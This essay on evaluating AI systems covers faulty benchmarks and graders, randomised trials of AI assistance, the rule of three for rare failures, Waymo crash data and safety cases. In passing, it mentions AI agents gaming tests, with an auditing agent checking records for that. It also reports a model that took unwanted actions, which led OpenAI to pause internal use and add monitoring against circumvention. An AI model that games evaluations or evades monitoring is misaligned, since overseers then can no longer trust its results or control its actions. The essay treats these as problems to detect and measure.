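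The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports similar effects. When Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch also tested GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that rent out access to it. On the same science questions, the model scored about 80% through some companies and under 40% through others. Causes of such differences include cut-off answers and length limits lower than the company advertised.

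A test set-up can also make a task too easy. When Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off the internet and deletes the project's later history so that a model can't look up how people fixed the bug.

### When the test causes the failure

A false failure can lead people to conclude that a whole kind of program has reached its limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, reported that language models' accuracy collapsed to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. One puzzle was to get pairs of people across a river, with rules about who may be left with whom. In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that this puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the models had lost points for not solving impossible puzzles.

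The reply also objected to how the Apple researchers had used the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time. The models had to write out every move, and *n* discs take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. If a move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes), 15 discs need over 300,000 tokens, but the models were allowed only 64,000. Ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit alone doesn't explain failures at that size, unless a model had already used most of its tokens on reasoning. It is fair to conclude that some of the reported failures were false and that the others still need an explanation.

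### Checking a test before relying on it

The evaluator should first solve some tasks by hand, with the same information the program gets and without looking at the answer key. A random sample of 30 tasks is enough to find common faults, but if none turn up, up to 11% of all the tasks could still be faulty, by the Wilson interval. It also helps to add to the sample tasks that every program fails, because the key may be wrong, and tasks that even weak programs pass, because the grader may be lenient.

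Next, the evaluator should run answers known to be good or bad through the grader. The official solution should pass, but this is a weak test because whoever wrote the grader probably had that solution in mind. Correct solutions by people who haven't seen it are a much stronger test. The bad answers should include an empty one, one that lists every possibility, and some that are wrong in a single detail. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench within minutes.

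Somebody then has to read the records of what the program did, because a failure may be due to a cut-off answer or a crashed tool, and the program may have succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a way to make cheating harder in a large test. The agent being tested can't reach the final test data, a separate agent calculates the score, and an auditing agent reads every record for signs of gaming. The researchers had checked the auditing agent against human judgement.

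Finally, the evaluator can calculate how far the grader's errors move the score. Suppose a share *t* of the program's letters are good, and the grader rejects a share *r* of good letters and accepts a share *b* of bad ones. The measured score is

*m* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*b*,

so the true share is *t* = (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *r* − *b*).

Suppose the program scores 80%, and the hospital's checks show that the grader rejects 2% of good letters and accepts 30% of bad ones. Then only about 74% of the letters are good, since (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.98 − 0.30) ≈ 0.74. If the 30% comes from 15 of 50 bad letters, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 44%. Uncertainty about that rate alone means the true share of good letters could be anywhere from 67% to 77%.

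A grader that accepts bad work distorts low scores most, because there is more bad work to accept. If 5% of the letters are good, and the grader accepts all of those and 10% of the bad ones, the program scores 14.5%, almost three times its true score. When scores are high, rejecting good work matters more.

A grader that makes errors at the same rates for two programs shrinks the gap between their scores but keeps them in order. With the rates above, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 6.8. If the rates differ, the order can change. Suppose 70% of each program's letters are good, but the grader accepts 40% of one program's bad letters and 20% of the other's, perhaps because it tends to accept letters written in the first one's style. The first program will score about 81% and the second about 75%. To catch this, the hospital has to measure the grader's error rates separately on each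 program's letters.

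## Measuring usefulness with real people and real work

Even a flawless grader measures only the program's output, but the hospital is buying the program for doctors to use. A doctor on a night shift has to notice an alarm, believe it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI program than without it, and in both cases did worse than the program alone.

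An accurate program can fail to help because people ask it the wrong question, ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. They can also spend more time checking and fixing its output than it saves them.

### Chatbots and medical advice

Bean and colleagues measured some of these losses in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios that described the symptoms as their own. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

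| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Another model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, and it named one in somewhat under half of its answers.

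The transcripts show why people didn't get the full benefit of what the models knew. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People also chose badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

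The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions when the people using them scored below 20% in the study. Simulated patients did much better than real people at naming conditions, and they found different scenarios hard.

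Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer needed only one correct condition, and people listed just 1.3 on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right. But this doesn't explain why the control group, scored by the same rule, did better than the chatbot users. More serious limits are that the participants weren't ill or frightened and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score wouldn't show this.

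### Feeling faster

People can also be wrong about whether a program has helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. On average, these had worked for five years on the large open-source projects in the study. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. In most cases the equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The table below includes METR's later trial, and a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

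| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

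The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Weeks of using it had hardly changed their minds about its effect. They weren't bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

Screen recordings suggest where some of the time went. With AI, the programmers wrote less code themselves, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

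The result depended heavily on what was measured. When the programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a company that counted lines would have reported a large gain from the same tasks. Of the 14 studies of programmers' productivity in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), five counted lines or commits (saved sets of changes to the code) instead of measuring time.

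The 19% slowdown also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to two hours and shortens a ten-hour task to eight. The average change is +40% (the mean of +100% and −20%), but total time falls by 9%, from 11 hours to 10. The change in total hours is usually the more useful figure for a manager who pays for hours. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reanalysed METR's data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average. Random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, and without a correction for this the slowdown was 34%.

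All these versions show a slowdown, but they don't show which tasks AI slowed down, because nobody did the same task twice. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The trial tested the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, with programmers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in other settings, or that later tools would do so even in this one. It would be a mistake in October 2026 to quote the 19% figure as a fact about current tools. The finding that people misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points also comes from just 16 people, but it seems more likely to last because it concerns people's judgement more than the tools.

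### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The last two rows of the table show the results. In METR (2026), "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took 18% less time, not more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

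Suppose there are 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. It saves 40 of 200 hours, or 20%. If the programmers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the trial covers only 70 tasks, and AI saves 10 of 140 hours, or about 7%. That is about a third of the true figure, even though every measurement is correct and every coin flip is fair.

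*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated that AI saved 6% of the programmers' time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save a lot. That fits METR's view that the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have saved the most time. Some programmers had also started to run several AI agents at once and do other work while they waited, which made the hours they reported for a task less reliable. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

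METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about their gains from AI. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but if the project hardly needed one, the gain in value is small.

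We can't tell from the survey how large the real gain was. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they were probably keener on AI than most. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

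### Checking and repair

Some of the work that AI appears to save is only postponed. Lijo imagines two analysts who ask a model to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst appears to have saved 84 minutes and the first only 56, but somebody else will have to deal with the wrong figures.

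Lijo suggests reporting a break-even cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if fixing an error takes less than ten hours on average. To calculate this, somebody has to check the finished work for errors in the same way with and without the tool.

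Trusting a model too much makes work look faster. Lijo had one AI model check another's draft briefs against company filings, and told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did. Compared with when it was given the true rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment tested software, so it only suggests how people might behave. But Lijo also cites a trial in which consultants did a task chosen because the model was bad at it. Those who had the model finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

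In shared programming projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept and do much of the checking. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whose automatic tests have faults. Most of the changes had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Without this control group, a reader would blame the models even for rejections caused by changing standards or a strict reviewer. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers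 than when graded by the tests.

The correction is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 cases, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 54% to 80%. If the maintainers approved 34% of the passing AI changes, the corrected rate would be 50%, but it could be from 43% to 63%.

Some rejections were for style, which may not matter to a buyer with a small private program. Others were for changes that broke something else or didn't fix the reported fault. METR stresses that the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. It also says better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result shows that a buyer shouldn't read a 60% test score as 60% of the work done, but it doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code.

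### More code, but few more releases

A large gain in one step can become a small gain overall if people have to check, combine and release what AI produces. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

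A gap like this can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that writing code is 35% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A release that took 100 hours now takes 65 + 35/2.8 = 77.5, so the same people can make 29% more releases. The 35% is invented, and part of the gap may come from programmers splitting the same work into smaller commits, which raises the number of commits.

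Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. This is a good reason not to judge usefulness by counting apps, but total use is an imperfect measure too, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace a worse one without raising the total. The programmers also chose when to adopt the tools. Matching them with similar people helps, but somebody about to start a busy project may be more likely to try a new tool, and would have written more code anyway.

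Reviewing is one step that can delay the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. Each programmer submitted about 1.7 times as many changes, while spending on AI tools per change rose more than tenfold. Average review times were about 12% longer for programmers who had adopted AI.

### When a trial finds no clear effect

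A trial can also test whether a program helps people do something dangerous. By 2025, language models were beating experts on written tests of virology and laboratory planning, which raised the fear that they could help a beginner make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

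Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The judges didn't know which group each sample came from. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models grew more convinced that models would have helped.

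The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half, so they don't show that the danger was imaginary.

The interval is so wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but saw only nine successes. At such low rates, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant effect 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if they made no difference. Finding no significant effect raises the odds of "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a factor of only about 1.5 (0.95/0.64). In Mayo's terms, the claim that models don't help has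 not passed a severe test.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is some evidence against a very large effect on the average beginner using mid-2025 models.

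The trial is much weaker evidence about the worst case, because someone who wanted to do harm might be more skilled or persistent than a paid volunteer, and could use newer models and better tools. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. The trial does show that a high score on a written test can't replace measuring what people manage to do in the lab.

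### Designing a field trial

Before the hospital buys the X-ray program, it could run a randomised trial, and it would first have to decide what to randomise. If chance decides for each X-ray whether the doctor sees the program's answer, the two groups of X-rays will be very similar. But doctors may grow less careful with all X-rays once they are used to the program, and this comparison would miss that. Randomising by shift or by doctor would be closer to real use, but the hospital would need more patients, because results from the same shift or doctor tend to be alike.

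The control group should work as it does now, with the usual reference books and colleagues to ask. The group with the program should be free to ignore it, as the programmers in METR's study were, because the hospital won't be able to make anyone pay attention to the program if it buys it.

The outcome should be something the hospital wants for its own sake, such as the share of pneumonia patients who get the right treatment within, say, six hours. The number of X-rays read per hour and the share of doctors who like the program don't meet that standard. The hospital should also record unnecessary treatments and all the staff time involved, including time spent on extra scans after false alarms. A panel that doesn't know which group a patient was in should use later scans and records to decide who really had pneumonia. The hospital should register the plan before the first patient arrives.

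Suppose that 80% of ill patients now get the right treatment in time, and the hospital hopes to raise this to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 325 ill patients in each group. If one patient in ten is ill, that means about 6,500 patients in total, and more if results tend to be similar within a shift. With only 1,000 patients, the confidence interval would probably be too wide to show whether the program helps. Hong and colleagues' experience also suggests running a small pilot first, because a wrong guess about the control group's success rate can invalidate the calculation.

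The trial has to last long enough for habits to form. In the first week, doctors may check every alarm out of curiosity, and by the third month they may accept them all. Some errors also take time to discover, such as a missed pneumonia that brings the patient back ten days later.

The hospital should then count everybody in the group they were randomly assigned to, including doctors who switched the program off and patients who left early. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants quit or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not having finished. Among those who stayed, the advantage of having a model became statistically significant for growing cells (80% succeeded with a model, against 63% without). That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who stay when they have a model may differ from people who stay when they don't. In the chatbot trial,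 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, but the numbers were similar in all four groups, so this probably distorted the result little.

People who refuse to take part are harder to deal with, because they never appear in the data. The hospital should at least record how many doctors decline, why they decline, and which kinds of patient doctors keep out of the trial. METR is considering running shorter trials with better pay, having researchers choose the tasks, and assigning each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. None of these changes would completely solve the problem. Tasks chosen by researchers may be unlike real work, and a programmer who won't give up AI for half the tasks is even less likely to give it up for all of them.

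Language models change every few months, so a program built on one is often out of date by the end of a trial. This is a good reason to start the trial before everyone depends on the program and to keep the procedure ready for reuse. After buying the program, the hospital can give each major update to a randomly chosen half of the shifts first and compare the same outcomes. No doctor then has to work without the program, but the comparison shows only whether the new version is better than the old one.

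## Judging safety when the tests found no failure

A field trial with 6,500 patients can show whether a program helps doctors treat pneumonia sooner, but a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses will probably not occur during the trial. The builders can truthfully report that they tested the program and saw nothing dangerous. The number of tests they ran mostly determines how reassuring that report is.

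Take the program that drafts letters to patients' family doctors, and count a letter as a dangerous failure if it gives the wrong dose of a drug. The hospital checks 1,000 letters and finds no wrong doses. If the program gets a dose wrong with probability *p*, and the letters are independent, the chance of *n* clean letters in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

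*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

A program that makes no dosing errors in 1,000 test letters could still give a wrong dose in 0.3% of letters. If many hospitals used it to write a million letters a day, at that rate 3,000 of them would be dangerous.

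| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | practically zero |

Passing 1,000 tests without a failure is strong evidence that a program fails less than once in 100 uses, but little evidence that it fails less than once in 10,000.

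Requiring a test run without a failure also rejects good programs. Suppose the hospital requires three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, and the program's true rate is one in three million. The program fails only a third as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 37% chance of passing.

### When the assumptions are false

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

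If the testers made their 1,000 letters from 50 patient records by changing names and dates, the letters may count as only 50 trials, like repeated X-rays of the same patient. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 6% instead of 0.3%.

Now suppose 2% of real letters are about dialysis patients, who often need unusual doses, and the program gets one in ten of those letters wrong. That makes 2,000 dangerous letters per million. If the test includes no dialysis patients, the program will pass no matter how many letters the hospital checks. Testers who think of such a group can check it separately. If they found no failures in 1,000 dialysis letters, that would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in that group, and of 0.006% on its contribution to the overall rate. If the hospital picked letters at random, it would have to check about 50,000 to get 1,000 about dialysis patients.

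If reviewers notice only a share *d* of the wrong doses, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If they notice half, 1,000 letters in which they find no wrong dose give a bound of 0.6%. The hospital can measure *d* by adding letters with deliberate errors, although reviewers may spot those more easily than the program's own mistakes.

People can also misuse a correct bound. It is the highest rate that fits the results reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose a program has ten parts, and each ran 1,000 times without failing. Each part's bound is 0.3%, and the ten bounds add up to 3%. But if the parts' failure rates added up to 3%, the tests would have produced about 30 failures. The correct bound on the total is 0.3%, the same as for a single part. *The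 Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. If an old treatment harmed 20 of 1,000 patients and a new one harmed none of 100, someone who compares the old treatment's 2% with the new one's upper bound of 3% will reject the new treatment merely because fewer people have had it.

### Why testing can't reach the rarest failures

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. An often-quoted requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

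In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

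Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the testing needed by enough. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six other programs and estimated that discovering the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

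They allow an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. The letter program doesn't easily qualify, because checking the letters takes too long. A computer could draft three million letters fairly fast, but checking them by hand at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of one person's work. An automatic grader is much faster, but the test then can't reveal failures that the grader misses.

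### What millions of driverless miles show

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that they do no worse. If there were one death, they would need to drive about 435 million miles.

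Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, we would expect one or two deaths, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes.

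Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo reports how many fewer crashes its cars had than people would have had over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas, and the other two columns follow from its figures:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Involving Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
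| Injured pedestrian | 93% | 86 | about 92 | about 6 |

The gap between 185 and 1,025 is too large to be due to chance. The figure for serious crashes is less precise because it is based on about three crashes. Chance variation in that count alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The figures for human drivers are estimates too. Waymo starts from police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that nobody reported. The conclusion doesn't depend on this correction, because the reduction would still be about three-quarters without it.

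The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

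The IIHS researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they counted only 22% of the 736 crashes in the federal reports on automated vehicles. They could calculate a rate for Waymo because it publishes its mileage, which its competitors don't have to do.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people in old cars, so the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A city that expects robotaxis to replace some of its present traffic should still compare them with that traffic, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and driving their own new car needs a comparison with attentive drivers in new cars, which these figures don't provide. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University,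 also warns in the article that aggregate safety figures can be used as publicity and to play down unusual incidents.

The evidence for fewer injuries on these city streets is strong. It is much weaker for snow or motorways, and we can infer little from it about future versions of the software. A good record with earlier versions can't rule out a faulty update, which could reach thousands of cars on the same day, so their failures would not be independent.

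### Fixing the failures and testing again

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 20 of 1,000 test prompts. The builders train it to refuse those 20 and rerun the test, and it passes on all 1,000. If the chatbot learned to refuse only those 20 prompts, it will still fail on about 2% of new ones, but a reader who applied the rule of three to the second test would conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

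The repair turned the test prompts into training data, so the builders need new prompts, collected the same way, to test whether the repair works on prompts it wasn't trained on. If the failure rate were still 2%, the chance of 150 clean answers in a row would be 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.3% takes another 1,000 clean answers.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to become confident that a repair hasn't done so is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Earlier runs without failure tested the old program, so they are evidence about the repaired one only to the extent that the two behave the same way.

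*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model after it took unwanted actions, then added safeguards. To test its new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work on failures like those, but including incidents that the safeguards' designers had never seen would have been much more informative. OpenAI also reports several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention, which is better evidence because the situations were new.

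### Other evidence of safety

Builders often reply that they know more about a program than its test results show. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much more builders would need to know. If you start with no idea of a program's failure rate and see it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. In the simplest version of their model, earlier knowledge counts as *b* extra hours without a failure, and the chance becomes (*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*). To have an even chance of another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, you need earlier knowledge equivalent to 999,000 hours without a failure, so the test adds almost nothing to what you already had to know.

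A development method's good track record is usually weak evidence that its next program will be safe. If a method has produced eight safe programs out of eight, and you know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be safe. The formula assumes the ninth program is similar to the others, and they say nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Similarity is even harder to judge for learned programs, because retraining can change behaviour that the builders meant to leave alone.

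Testers can also learn from near-failures. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so testers can measure how likely a dangerous answer was even if the model never gave one. Suppose the highest probability of a dangerous answer is 1 in 100,000 among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. If this probability keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, a million prompts will include one that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses this kind of extrapolation.

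The method assumes that the trend continues and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of similar reasoning about ordinary software, where a tiny change in the input can cause an abrupt failure. Engineers can overload a bridge to see how much spare strength it has, but most software has no comparable measure of stress. A language model's probabilities may change more smoothly, but this needs checking. A team can make a forecast from its first 1,000 prompts and test it on the next 100,000. Even a method that passes this test will miss a kind of failure that left no sign in the test results.

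Staged release doesn't require a forecast. If the letter program gets a dose wrong once in 10,000 letters, a hospital that sends 1,000 letters a day will send one dangerous letter every ten days on average. If the seller launched with a million letters a day, about 100 would be dangerous on the first day. After 30 days without a wrong dose at the first hospital, or 30,000 letters, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the error rate, and the seller can expand to more hospitals.

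Staged release works only if somebody notices failures quickly, the seller can withdraw the program, and the early users resemble the later ones. OpenAI reported that limited, monitored use revealed failures its tests had missed, which supports the approach. But staged release is a poor defence against a failure so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

The hospital can also limit what the program may do. It could require a doctor to sign every letter, or have the program leave the dose blank and let ordinary software copy it from the prescription record. With the second option, a letter would give the wrong dose only if the copying software had a fault, and that software is small and much easier to check than a language model. But a more restricted program is often less useful, and the restriction itself can fail.

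### Safety cases

Somebody has to combine this evidence into a judgement. In many industries, that takes the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think an advanced model is safe enough to develop or release. A very short one for the letter program might read, with invented numbers:

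> The program drafts 73,000 letters a year for our hospital, and at most one of them should go out with a wrong dose. Reviewers checked 3,000 letters and found no wrong doses, so we assume at most one draft in 1,000 has one. Separate software compares each dose with the prescription record and holds back any letter that differs. It caught all 3,000 wrong doses we planted, so we assume it misses at most one in 1,000. With both, at most one letter in a million should go out with a wrong dose, or about one every 14 years.

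Writing the argument down makes it easier to criticize. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the check catches the program's real mistakes as reliably as the planted ones. Suppose a nurse typed the wrong dose into the prescription record and the program copied it. The check would find no difference, and reviewers who relied on the same record would have missed the error too. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with programs that separate teams write for the same task. Using several of these programs makes a system more reliable, but much less than it would if they failed independently, partly because the same inputs are difficult for all of them.

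In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run of a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommended precautions include cleaning the training data, isolating models, keeping tamper-proof records and monitoring models live. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage of training, not deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

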